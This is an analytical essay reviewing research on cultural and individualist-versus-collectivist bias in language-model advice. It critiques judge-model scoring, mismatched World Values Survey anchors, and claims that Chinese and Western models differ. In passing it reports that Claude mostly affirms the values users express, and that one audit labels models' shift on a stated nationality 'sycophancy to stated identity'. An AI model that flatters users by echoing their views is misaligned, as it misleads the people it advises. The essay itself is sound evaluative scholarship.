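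Each judge received the reply and the user's country, but not the dilemma. It gave an overall score and separate scores for autonomy, authority and family, on a scale from 1 (strongly collectivist) through 3 (balanced) to 5 (strongly individualist). The instruction contained no definitions or examples, so each judge used its own standard for balanced advice.

The overall scores of the two judges correlated at 0.575. Averaging two judges cancels some of their individual errors, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the average:

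$$\frac{2r}{1+r}=\frac{2\times 0.575}{1.575}\approx 0.73$$

That is good enough for comparing averages over many replies, but not for trusting the score of a single reply. This conclusion assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If both judges treat "set boundaries with your parents" as ordinary good sense, their shared bias raises the correlation, so we can't detect the bias from their agreement.

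Jeripity Venkata acknowledges this risk and expects it to inflate the scores, but it seems at least as likely to lower them. A judge that treats individualist advice as normal would score it 3, for balanced, which would hide the bias. Raters from the countries concerned could settle this, but the study had no human raters.

Knowing the user's country could also sway a judge, and the data allow a small test of this. English is the study's language for Nigeria, so the Nigerian prompts without a label are identical to the American baseline prompts. The replies averaged 4.17 when the judges' instruction named Nigeria and 4.23 when it named the United States. This is weak evidence, with only thirty replies per country, but it suggests that the country name alone did not affect the judges' scores much.

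The separate scores are harder to interpret. Llama's were nearly all neutral, so only DeepSeek's are usable. DeepSeek scored the advice very high on autonomy, at 4.62 for Claude, 4.64 for GPT-5.4 and 4.37 for Gemini. Its average family score, 2.77, is ambiguous. Jeripity Venkata takes it to mean that the models push users away from family duty. But the instruction defined the numbers the same way for all four scores, with anything below 3 leaning collectivist, so the score may instead mean that the advice slightly favoured the family.

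### The gap between advice and local values

Jeripity Venkata subtracted a human anchor from the judges' score for each reply. The anchor is the country's average answer to one question from the World Values Survey, converted to a scale from 1 to 5. A positive gap is supposed to mean that the model is more individualist than people in that country.

The average gap was +0.76. It was nearly the same for GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89) and smaller for Gemini (+0.46). The dilemma about women's careers had the largest gap (+1.85), followed by arranged marriage (+1.78) and unhappy marriage (+1.44). Only challenging a manager had a gap clearly below zero (−0.26). Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models learned this caution from management forums and human resources guides, where the usual advice to employees is to work within the hierarchy.

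The paper singles out Nigeria (+1.85) and India (+0.82) as the countries with the largest gaps. Japan has the only negative one (−0.43), which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded. However, the paper's own tables of scores and anchors put India fifth. These averages, calculated from those tables, can differ from the published gaps by a few hundredths:

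| User's country | Average score of replies | Average anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.70 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

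Replies to Japanese users scored about the same as replies to Chinese and Mexican users. Japan's gap is negative because its anchor is so high. The finding therefore depends on whether that anchor is right.

### The anchors come from the wrong questions

The paper gives the WVS item number for every anchor. In the official Wave 7 questionnaire of the World Values Survey, only one of the five items matches its label:

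| Item | Label in the audit | What the item asks | Dilemmas that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | How important religion is in the respondent's life | Therapy, religious event |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives | Eldest child, harmful relative |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad | Arranged match, unhappy marriage |
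| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government | Degree, manager, doctor |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities | Work after marriage |

Eight of the ten dilemmas therefore have an anchor on a different subject. Jeripity Venkata had GPT-4o independently match the dilemmas to the five topics, and its matches agreed with the original ones for seven dilemmas, but this check covered only topics, so it couldn't catch a wrong item number.

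The German data suggest that the study used answers to the wrong questions, not just the wrong question numbers, so the error may not be harmless. The real divorce item is Q185. In the World Values Survey (2023) file for Germany, 40% of respondents call divorce always justifiable, and the average answer is about 7.4 out of 10. The study's formula converts that average to 3.84, but its "divorce" anchor for Germany is 2.35. Japan's anchor is 5.00, which makes sense for the question about authority, since 81% of respondents in the World Values Survey (2023) file for Japan call greater respect for authority a bad thing.

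The conversion to the five-point scale has a problem of its own. The stated formula is

$$\hat{x}=1+4\,\frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}$$

where $x$ is the country's average answer and $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ are the ends of the response scale. An anchor of exactly 5.00 would then require everyone in the country to choose the last option. But 17% of the Japanese respondents said they didn't mind greater respect for authority, and 2% welcomed it. Their average is 2.79 on a three-point scale, which converts to 4.59.

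The anchors of exactly 1.00 and 5.00 make more sense if $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ were the lowest and highest country averages. Other data fit this too. On confidence in universities, the stated formula gives China 2.07 from the World Values Survey file, but the published anchor is 1.59. The United States figures for Q45 are much closer, at 2.13 from the World Values Survey (2024) file and 2.10 as published. If Nigeria and Japan set the ends of that scale, the American figure implies a Nigerian average of about 1.10, meaning that nearly every Nigerian respondent welcomed more respect for authority, which could be checked in the Nigerian file.

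Rescaling by country stretches even small differences between countries to the full width of the scale. It also limits the possible gap. Japan's anchor is 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas, and no reply can score above 5, so even the most individualist advice could not produce a positive gap there. Using the stated formula for Q45, though, would only shrink Japan's average gap from −0.43 to −0.35. The choice of questions is probably the bigger problem, because disliking authority and approving of divorce are different attitudes.

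The stereotype explanation could still be correct. The World Values Survey's *9 Distinctive Trends in Japan* (2021) reports that Japanese respondents dislike authority and feel little duty to provide long-term care for their parents. Q38 of the questionnaire covers that duty and would have suited the dilemma about the eldest child far better than a question about business executives.

The overall gap of +0.76 is no better supported than the Japanese one. The anchors average 3.05, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, so the gap adds little information beyond the average reply's score of 3.81. Even with the right survey questions, a 3 from a judge reading advice might not mean the same as a 3 calculated from survey answers.

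### What the judges' scores show without the anchors

Adding the average anchor back to each dilemma's gap recovers the judges' scores. Replies averaged 4.26 on women's careers and 4.21 on arranged marriage, well above the overall average of 3.81. Replies on unhappy marriage, which seemed to show a strong bias, averaged 3.87, close to the overall average.

Workplace advice is still an exception, but a weaker one. Advice about challenging a manager averaged 3.11, so the judges found it balanced and much less individualist than the advice about marriage. The claim that models are more deferential than local people no longer holds, because its anchor was confidence in the government. The finding that Gemini scored lower is still valid because all three models had the same anchors.

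Comparisons between the four conditions are also valid, because the anchor for a given country and dilemma cancels out. The country label has a large effect. The unlabelled English prompts scored 4.23 on average. Adding "I am from India" lowered the average to 3.05, and naming China, Mexico or Japan lowered it to 3.50. Naming Germany raised it to 4.40. The models thus adjust their advice in the direction that common beliefs about these countries would suggest.

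The drop was largest in Gemini, at 1.21 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.55 for Claude. Claude's interval includes zero, which is not surprising with only ten baseline replies per model. Jeripity Venkata calls GPT-5.4's response to the label "sycophancy to stated identity". That seems harsh, since a user who mentions their country probably wants the model to take it into account.

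To isolate the effect of prompt language, Jeripity Venkata compared labelled prompts in English and in the local language. The local language made Claude's advice more collectivist by 0.14 points ($p=0.017$) and Gemini's more individualist by the same amount ($p=0.034$). GPT-5.4's shift of 0.09 towards individualism was not significant. Neither Claude's nor Gemini's result meets the threshold of $p<0.0167$ needed to correct for three tests, although Claude's is very close. The opposite effects are therefore suggestive at best, and Google Translate may have changed the tone of the prompts it produced.

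For Chinese users, scores depended on the label rather than the language. Averaged over the three models, labelled prompts scored 3.50 in both Mandarin and English, while unlabelled Mandarin prompts scored 3.95.

### What Claude says to real users

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied real conversations instead of invented dilemmas. They sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on interpretation than on facts. A Claude model then labelled the values in each reply, including implied ones. For example, if a user complains about their role at work and Claude suggests reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency".

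The study identified 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%), which are mostly about being a good assistant. "Filial piety" is among the many rare values. Jeripity Venkata cites the study as showing that Claude emphasises personal autonomy and individual enablement in about 35% of exchanges, but no single value comes close to that figure, and autonomy isn't among the ten most common.

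The study's conversations about relationship advice come closest to the dilemmas. "Healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" appeared much more often there than in other conversations. The idea of boundaries leans individualist because it starts from the individual's need for protection from others, while mutual respect fits either family of values.

Huang and colleagues also found that Claude supports the values its users express far more often than it resists them. It supported them strongly in 28.2% of conversations and mildly in 14.5%, and resisted them in 5.4%. In a fifth of the supportive replies to users who expressed a value, Claude expressed the same value back. This makes the one-sided wording of the ten dilemmas more of a concern. A user who says she doesn't want to give up her career may get advice about autonomy because she raised it.

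Human reviewers found that the value labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time. The researchers note that using Claude to assess Claude could still bias the results. Short English labels may also miss values from other cultures. The researchers break down the results by task, by the user's values and by model, but not by country, so the results don't show whether Indian and American users get different advice.

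### Comparing what models write with what people write

Lee, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook*, keep a human reference but take it from human writing instead of a survey. Their method, DOVE, codes human and model texts in the same way, so it doesn't have to convert survey answers into scores for advice. It has four steps:

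1. The researchers collect texts by people in China, Japan, South Korea and the United States, mostly blogs, essays and answers on question sites. The full set has 15,213 texts on 824 topics.
2. A language model picks out the values that each text expresses. An algorithm condenses these into a codebook of 213 values, merging near-duplicates such as "Filial Respect" and "Filial Piety" and splitting values that cover too much.
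3. The tested model writes its own texts on the same topics, and the method codes them with the same codebook.
4. An *optimal transport* calculation measures how much weight would have to move between values, and how far, to turn the model's distribution into the human one.

Leaving out a smoothing term, the last step finds

$$\min_{\pi\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}D_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\mathbf{1}\,\|\,a)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\top}\mathbf{1}\,\|\,b)$$

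Here $a$ and $b$ are the human and model distributions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the weight that moves between values $i$ and $j$, and $D_{ij}$ is the penalty for moving it. This penalty is low if the two values have similar meanings or often occur in the same human texts. The KL terms penalise unmatched weight. A society split between filial duty and independence can have the same average on an individualism scale as one where everybody is lukewarm about both, but the distributions of values in their writing would differ.

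Lee and colleagues tested twelve open models, three from each country. To check validity, they compared each method's scores with how well the models detected offensive language in the four cultures. The correlations were low, at 0.32 for DOVE and 0.16 for a WVS questionnaire. With twelve models, a single correlation would need to be about 0.58 to be statistically significant, although these figures are averages over several tests. Detecting offensive language is also an odd test of whether a model shares a culture's values.

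The methods in the same comparison agreed little with each other. DOVE's scores had an average correlation of only 0.06 with those of the five other methods. Four of those five, including the WVS questionnaire, correlated negatively, on average, with the rest. An auditor's choice of method can therefore change which models seem closest to Chinese values.

DOVE measures closeness to a culture as a whole, so its score doesn't show whether a model puts autonomy or harmony first. The kind of writing may also affect the result, since the Chinese texts include a collection of essays while some of the American ones come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Four Korean annotators checked whether the codes fitted 50 texts and agreed moderately well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.56). All 50 texts were in Korean or English, so the check didn't cover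 how well the method identifies values in Chinese texts.

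## Do Chinese models put harmony first and Western models autonomy?

There is probably no general rule that Chinese models put harmony first and Western models put autonomy first. Seven studies report some version of this split, but most of them compare one or two companies from each country, and two comparisons of eight or more models found no such pattern. The best evidence for a split comes from a study of free-text answers about loyalty to family and organisation, in which four Chinese models all scored as more collectivist than four American ones. But each group answered in its home language, so the difference could come from the language rather than the models.

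Kan and colleagues make the boldest claim, in a four-page workshop paper from January 2026. Its abstract reports "a stark contrast" between Chinese and Western models, based on a three-stage audit, but doesn't name the models, describe the stages or give any figures. Readers therefore can't tell from the abstract how large the contrast is, or whether Western models rank autonomy above harmony or only rank it higher than Chinese models do. The paper recommends developing locally aligned models. This recommendation depends on the contrast being real, so it matters whether other researchers find it too.

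### Free-text answers

The most detailed comparison is still *LLM-GLOBE*, from 2024. Karinshak and colleagues tested four American models (Claude, Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and four Chinese ones (GLM-4, Ernie 3.5, Ernie 4.0 and Qwen-14B) on the nine dimensions of the GLOBE programme. Two of these concern collectivism. *In-group collectivism* is pride, loyalty and cohesiveness in families and organisations, and *institutional collectivism* is how far institutions reward collective action and resource sharing.

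In the free-text part, each model had to make and briefly explain a decision in each of 100 scenarios per dimension. The researchers wrote ten scenarios for each dimension and GPT-4 wrote the rest. In one scenario, a professor can give a bonus point either to each student who submits a course evaluation or to the whole class if enough students submit one. All four American models rewarded individuals, while GLM-4, Qwen and Ernie 3.5 chose the group reward. Qwen added that if too few students took part, only those who submitted an evaluation should get the point.

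Judge models scored the answers from 1 to 7, where 7 means that the answer strongly shows the trait:

| Dimension | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| In-group collectivism | 4.51 | 5.10 |
| Institutional collectivism | 4.59 | 4.84 |
| Assertiveness | 4.29 | 3.94 |
| Future orientation | 6.20 | 5.54 |
| Gender egalitarianism | 6.83 | 6.23 |
| Humane orientation | 6.29 | 5.27 |

The result for in-group collectivism is fairly convincing. Every Chinese model scored between 4.92 and 5.16, and every American one between 4.28 and 4.60. If origin made no difference, there would be a 1 in 70 chance of all four Chinese models scoring above all the American ones. The gap of 0.59 is modest, about a third of a standard deviation of the answers' scores, so individual answers overlap a lot. For institutional collectivism, the gap is smaller and Gemini scored higher than Qwen.

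However, both groups scored above the midpoint of 4 on both collectivism dimensions, so the American models weren't individualist in absolute terms. The largest gap in the comparison was on humane orientation, which covers being generous, caring and kind to others, and the American models scored 1.02 higher on it. If care for others counts as a relational value, the American models were the more relational ones here.

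The scoring method deserves a closer look, because it could have produced some of these gaps. Karinshak and colleagues used four judge models and chose their weights by fitting a regression to human ratings of 144 answers. The resulting score was

$$S=0.619\,G+0.433\,C-0.016\,E+0.014\,Q-0.372\,L+b$$

where $G$, $C$, $E$ and $Q$ are the scores from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Ernie 4.0 and Qwen-72B, $L$ is 1 for an answer in Chinese and 0 for one in English, and $b$ is a constant. The two Chinese judges have almost no influence, so this "jury" is in practice a pair of American models. It did match human ratings well on 72 further answers ($R^2=0.88$), which is more validation than most audits offer.

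The language term subtracts 0.37 points from every Chinese answer on every dimension. Without it, the assertiveness gap would disappear, but the in-group collectivism gap would grow from 0.59 to 0.96. The collectivism result therefore doesn't depend on this correction.

### Rating scales

The same study also used 75 items from the original GLOBE survey, which the models rated from 1 to 7 while playing employees of various ranks in 163 kinds of company. Here the Chinese models scored higher on all nine dimensions. GLM-4's score for power distance, the acceptance of unequal power, was 6.44, compared with 2.19 for its free-text answers. Karinshak and colleagues conclude that models differ in how they use the scale, and they trust the free-text results more.

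Centring the ratings supports that conclusion. The Chinese models averaged 4.54 over the nine dimensions and the American models 3.24. Subtracting these averages gives the following:

| | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| In-group collectivism, raw | 3.28 | 4.65 |
| In-group collectivism, centred | +0.03 | +0.11 |
| Institutional collectivism, raw | 3.83 | 5.08 |
| Institutional collectivism, centred | +0.59 | +0.54 |

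Raw gaps of more than a point shrink to almost nothing, and one of them changes direction.

A more basic problem is that the American models' ratings may have been scored backwards. An example item in the paper runs from 1 for "strongly agree" to 7 for "strongly disagree", so the researchers would have to reverse the answers before a high number could mean more of the trait. The American models averaged 2.35 on performance orientation and 2.82 on future orientation, where American managers had scored 6.14 and 5.31. Reversing all nine American averages, by subtracting them from 8, brings seven of them closer to the managers' scores. This is only a guess from the averages, but if it's right, the centred comparison is wrong too.

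*Unveiling Cultural Cognition in AI* (Tang, Zeng and Dong, 2025) used a scale that measures individualism and collectivism separately instead of treating them as opposites. The scale also divides each into a *horizontal* form, which assumes that people are equals, and a *vertical* form, which accepts competition or hierarchy. Horizontal collectivism is the closest of the four to harmony, and one of its items is "Maintaining harmony within my group is important".

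Eleven models rated the 32 items from 1 to 5, ten times each. This table adds up the points from the run closest to each model's average, with a maximum of 80 for individualism and for collectivism and 40 for horizontal collectivism:

| Model | Origin | Individualism | Collectivism | Difference | Horizontal collectivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | China | 52 | 38 | +14 | 20 |
| Ernie 3.5 | China | 59 | 48 | +11 | 25 |
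| Qwen2.5 | China | 57 | 50 | +7 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | US | 60 | 53 | +7 | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | US | 53 | 46 | +7 | 23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | US | 64 | 58 | +6 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US | 59 | 55 | +4 | 27 |
| Mistral 7B | France | 40 | 36 | +4 | 16 |
| Vicuna 7B | US | 44 | 46 | −2 | 22 |
| Moonshot-v1 | China | 58 | 62 | −4 | 28 |
| GPT-4o mini | US | 54 | 68 | −14 | 39 |

Two of the three models that lean most towards individualism are Chinese, and no Western model leans further that way than either of them. The model that leans most towards collectivism is American. On average, individualism scores exceed collectivism scores by 7 points in the Chinese models and by 1.7 in the Western ones. A tendency to rate everything highly can't explain this, since it would raise both totals. The Western models also score slightly higher on horizontal collectivism (25.9 against 23.5), although much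 of that difference comes from GPT-4o mini.

With so few models and so much variation within each country, these data are best read as showing no regional split on this scale. They don't show that Chinese models are more individualist. GLM-4-9B and Vicuna gave such different answers from run to run that their scores mean little, and without them the average leads are 4.7 and 2.3.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, reach a similar conclusion with newer models. They compared GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 with Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 4.5 and Qwen3-30B, each in English and Chinese. In the experiment closest to value priorities, the models rated 60 items on topics from collectivism scales, using a 1 to 7 scale, and gave reasons. The experiment showed no significant effect of model origin or language ($p=0.15$).

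Their other three main experiments, which are less relevant, also showed no overall effect of origin. These tested how models explain people's behaviour, whether models accept invalid arguments with collectivist conclusions, and how they expect relationships to develop. In the first, every model had to answer as an average Chinese person, which would probably hide any difference between Chinese and Western models. A $p$-value of 0.15 doesn't rule out a small difference either, but it does count against a "stark contrast" that would be obvious in any reasonable test.

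### Rankings from moral choices

The rankings in the appendix of *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) don't support a split between Chinese and Western models well, though the paper is often cited for it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro with ChatGLM2-6B and Ernie-Bot-turbo on 472 dilemmas, all in Chinese. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the dilemmas from a list of Chinese words for immoral behaviour, and Ernie wrote the rest where GPT-3.5 refused or misunderstood an idiom. In one dilemma, a divorced mother can get free treatment for her sick child through a sham marriage. Refusing the marriage counts towards honesty and truthfulness, and accepting it counts towards family and love.

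The researchers ranked 184 such principles by which ones won, using a method related to the Bradley–Terry model. They call Ernie more collectivist because "maintaining public safety and social order" is near the top of its ranking, but GPT-3.5 ranks that principle second, one place higher than Ernie does. They call GPT-3.5 and Gemini more individualist because "respect individual wishes" is in their top tens. But Ernie's top principle is "independency", which GPT-3.5 ranks fourth, and GPT-3.5's bottom ten includes "autonomy", "respect individual rights and freedoms" and "respecting personal choices".

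The labels probably don't measure what they name, since a model ranked respect for individual wishes seventh and respect for personal choices near the very bottom. The likely reason is that each principle appears in too few dilemmas. With one or two principles per option, the average principle appears only five to ten times, so its rank depends heavily on what else was at stake in those dilemmas.

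Liu, Zhu and colleagues also treat firmness as a sign of individualism, because the Chinese models were less certain of their choices. This inference seems weak. Ernie made the same choice in all three runs for 98% of the dilemmas, compared with 89% for each of the American models. ChatGLM did so for only 56%, but it is a small model with six billion parameters, and its inconsistency may have nothing to do with Chinese culture.

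The comparison with human answers doesn't settle the question. The 30 Chinese university students agreed most with GPT-3.5 and Gemini on individual dilemmas, but their ranking of principles was closest to ChatGLM's. Haslett and colleagues object that the study used the students as a stand-in for Western people. That objection doesn't fit the study's explanation of the ChatGLM result, that the model and the students share a Chinese background.

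### Keeping only the disagreements

A more recent paper, *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru and colleagues, February 2026), includes a chart in which American and Chinese models differ in the same directions as American and Chinese people on all six of Hofstede's dimensions. Much of the apparent size of these differences comes from how the researchers selected the data.

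Negru and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 72B whether they agreed with 281 statements from Kialo, a debating website. Each statement has a score from −2 to +2 on the dimensions it concerns, such as individualism. A model that agrees with the statement gets that score, and a model that disagrees gets the opposite score. For example, agreeing that organ donation should be mandatory gets −2 on individualism. The same four models supplied the statements' scores, and the researchers checked a sample against human ratings. The human raters differed from each other by an average of 1.20 points on individualism.

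For the chart, the researchers kept only the statements on which the two groups of models responded differently, then rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 100. Statements on which the groups agree add nothing to the gap between them. If the groups differ on a share $f$ of the statements, dropping the rest therefore gives

$$\text{gap on kept statements}=\frac{\text{gap on all statements}}{f}$$

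Suppose there are 100 statements, each scored +1 for the individualist side and −1 for the other, and the groups agree on 90. On the other ten, the American models take the individualist side seven times and the Chinese models three times. The gap between the groups' averages is 0.08 over all 100 statements. Over the ten kept statements, the American average is +0.4 and the Chinese average is −0.4, a gap of 0.8. Keeping only the statements on which the groups disagree makes the gap ten times as large. It also puts the groups on opposite sides of zero, which always happens when each group gives a clear answer and the two differ on average. A split at least as uneven as seven to three would happen by chance about a third of the time.

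Having only two models per group makes this worse. The group's response is the median of its two models' scores, so if one model switches to the opposite score, the group's response goes from a clear position to zero. A single unusual model can therefore determine which statements the researchers keep and what the group's average is.

Fortunately, Negru and colleagues also publish the averages over all relevant statements, of which there are 116 for individualism. With each model answering in its home language, they are:

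| Model | Individualism, from −2 to +2 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.13 |

The American average is 0.12 higher than the Chinese one, or 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Almost all of this difference comes from Llama. All four models lean slightly towards individualism. On each of the six dimensions, the gap between the two American models is larger than the gap between the American and Chinese averages. The full data are compatible with a small regional difference in individualism, but they don't support the paper's conclusion that models reflect the values of the countries where they were made.

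### OpenAI against Baidu

The largest reported gap comes from the study with the weakest design. In *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and Baidu's Ernie Bot 100 prompts about individualism and 100 about power distance. In one prompt, an engineer called Meiling must choose between a project that could make her career and helping her team meet a deadline. GPT-4 advised her to put her own project first, and Ernie advised her to help the team.

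On individualism, GPT-4 scored +1.21 and Ernie −0.89, on a scale from −2 to +2. This gap of 2.10 is about 17 times as large as the one Negru and colleagues found across all statements on a scale with the same limits. Forced dilemmas may well produce larger differences than debate statements do, but this study should be given very little weight. The researchers don't explain how they turned free-text answers into scores, and they asked each question only once. The methods section also names Ernie Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen only as examples of the Chinese model, so it is somewhat unclear which one they tested.

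In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) compare products from the same two companies, ChatGPT-3.5 and 4 and ErnieBot-3.5 and 4. The models answered multiple-choice questions from established psychological scales, and their answers largely matched the norms, values and ways of thinking of their home cultures. The paper also reports an experiment in which people whose culture matched the model's produced more useful, though not more original, ideas for local tasks. There was no such benefit for global tasks. A field study using reports from employees and their supervisors replicated these results.

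Two versions of one company's model probably share much of their training data and many design decisions, so the four models Tan and colleagues tested are closer to two independent cases than four. A difference between OpenAI's and Baidu's models may not hold between American and Chinese models in general.

*Evaluating Cultural and Linguistic Alignment Across the LLMs* (2025) tests models from other developers. In scenarios about identity, language and saving face, responses from GPT-4 and Claude emphasised individualism and directness, while those from DeepSeek and Qwen were more collectivist and indirect. However, indirectness is a style of communication, and a model could give individualist advice indirectly.

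### Does method explain the conflict?

The twenty-model audit by Haslett and colleagues measures how similar models are to people rather than how they rank harmony and autonomy, but its result also counts against a simple split between Chinese and Western models.

| Study | Models | Design | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kan and colleagues | Western and Chinese, unnamed in the abstract | Three-stage audit | Autonomy in Western models, harmony in Chinese ones |
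| *LLM-GLOBE* | 4 American, 4 Chinese | Free text, home languages | Chinese models more collectivist, American models more humane |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | 2 American, 2 Chinese | Forced choice, in Chinese | Reported split, with contrary rankings |
| Tan and colleagues | 2 from OpenAI, 2 from Baidu | Multiple-choice scales | Each largely matches its home culture |
| Fenech-Borg and colleagues | 1 American, 1 Chinese | Dilemmas and other prompts, asked once | Very large split |
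| *Evaluating Cultural and Linguistic Alignment Across the LLMs* | 2 American, 2 Chinese | Social scenarios | Split |
| Negru and colleagues | 2 American, 2 Chinese | Agreement with debate statements, home languages | Small gap, mostly from Llama |
| Tang and colleagues | 7 Western, 4 Chinese | Ratings of 32 items | No split |
| Sun and Wang | 4 American, 4 Chinese | Mostly ratings, both languages | No effect of origin |
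| Haslett and colleagues | 10 American, 10 Chinese | Two surveys, both languages | Both groups closer to Americans |

Differences in method explain at least part of the conflict, because the same model can appear collectivist in one study and individualist in another. Ernie 3.5 scored 5.14 for in-group collectivism in its free-text answers for *LLM-GLOBE*, higher than any American model. On the scale that Tang and colleagues used, its preference for individualism was stronger than any Western model's. The content of the questions may matter as much as the format. A model may well favour groups when deciding how a professor should reward a class, but independence when rating the statement "I am a unique individual".

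Language may also explain the reported split. *LLM-GLOBE* and the debate study tested each group in its home language, while Sun and Wang tested every model in both languages and found no split. Liu, Zhu and colleagues used only Chinese and still reported one, but the evidence for it is poor. The gap in *LLM-GLOBE* may therefore be partly or entirely a difference between answering in Chinese and answering in English.

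The evidence for a split is also weaker than the number of studies reporting one suggests. Four of the seven compare models from OpenAI and Baidu, and two of those four test no other company's models. Segerer's comparison used a different Chinese developer, DeepSeek, and didn't find the expected extra weight on benevolence and universalism. In the dilemma results that Liu, Gu and colleagues reprint, models from both regions favour community over the individual.

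Some Chinese models probably give slightly more weight to group loyalty when they write freely in Chinese. That is a much narrower claim than saying Chinese models put harmony first and Western models autonomy. None of the studies with published figures reports how often models choose autonomy over harmony when the two conflict.

### How old the tested models are

Most of the evidence for a split comes from models released in 2023 and 2024. Tan and colleagues published their paper in March 2026 but tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023. Sun and Wang tested the newest line-up in the table, mostly models from the first half of 2025, and found no effect of origin. In the study by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max ranked ten values similarly, but that is one pair of models. None of the comparisons in the table includes a model released in 2026, so they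 provide little evidence about the systems people use at the end of that year.

Chinese and American models may have become more alike, perhaps because developers increasingly train on similar data. But the newer studies use different questions from the older ones, and none of these studies used the same test on several generations of models from both countries. Tang and colleagues found no split among models from 2023 and 2024, which suggests that the models' age isn't the whole explanation.

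## Does the language of the question matter more than where the model was made?

Sometimes it does, but not reliably. When models write about Chinese and American politics, changing the prompt language affects the stance they take slightly more than swapping an American model for a Chinese one. On questions closer to values, two older models gave more group-minded answers in Chinese, but a follow-up with eight newer models found very little overall change.

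The answer affects how we read *LLM-GLOBE*, the best evidence that Chinese models are more collectivist, because the study tested each model only in its home language.

### How to separate language from origin

In a *crossed design*, every model answers every question in both languages, which gives four averages instead of two. Here is an invented example, with scores for harmony on a scale from 1 to 7:

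| | Asked in Chinese | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| American models | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The *origin effect* is the average gap between the rows, (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3. The *language effect* is the average gap between the columns, (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5. The *interaction* is the difference between the two groups' language gaps. Chinese models score 0.6 higher when asked in Chinese and American models score 0.4 higher, so the interaction is 0.2.

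A study that tests each model only in its home language gets just the 5.0 and the 4.2. The difference between those two cells is always the sum of the two effects:

$$\underbrace{5.0-4.2}_{\text{home-language gap}}=\underbrace{0.3}_{\text{origin}}+\underbrace{0.5}_{\text{language}}$$

The same gap of 0.8 would appear if origin explained everything, with Chinese models scoring 5.0 and American models 4.2 in either language. It would also appear if language explained everything, with every model scoring 5.0 in Chinese and 4.2 in English. Adding more models or questions doesn't separate the two explanations, because the Chinese models are still tested only in Chinese and the American models only in English.

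*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* has this problem in its main comparison, but it also tested each model on the statements in both languages, and the answers mostly stayed the same. Language is therefore unlikely to explain the small gap in individualism between its American and Chinese models. It is unknown whether the same is true of the free-text answers in *LLM-GLOBE*, because explaining a decision is a very different task from agreeing with a debate statement.

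### GPT and Ernie in two languages

The best-known evidence for a language effect comes from *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). The researchers gave psychological measures to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Baidu's Ernie 3.5, collecting 100 answers in Chinese and 100 in English for each measure.

Only some of the measures are about value priorities. These concern *social orientation*, meaning whether a person puts their own goals or the group's first. The rest concern *cognitive style*, or how a person habitually processes information. An analytic thinker concentrates on the object and formal logic, while a holistic thinker pays more attention to context.

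Lu and colleagues measured social orientation with four tasks. In three of them, the models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group", an example given in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*. In the fourth, the models chose which of several pairs of circles, with different amounts of overlap, best showed a person's relationship with family, friends, relatives or colleagues. Both models gave more interdependent answers in Chinese, agreeing more with the collectivist statements and choosing circles that overlapped more.

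The three tasks on cognitive style also came out as the researchers had predicted. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, describes them:

- The models read about someone's behaviour and judged how far personality or circumstances caused it. In Chinese they put more weight on circumstances.
- They judged arguments that are logically valid but absurd, such as one proving that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants. In Chinese they rejected more of these.
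- They estimated how likely things were to change, for example whether two children who fight in kindergarten might become lovers as adults. The estimates were higher in Chinese.

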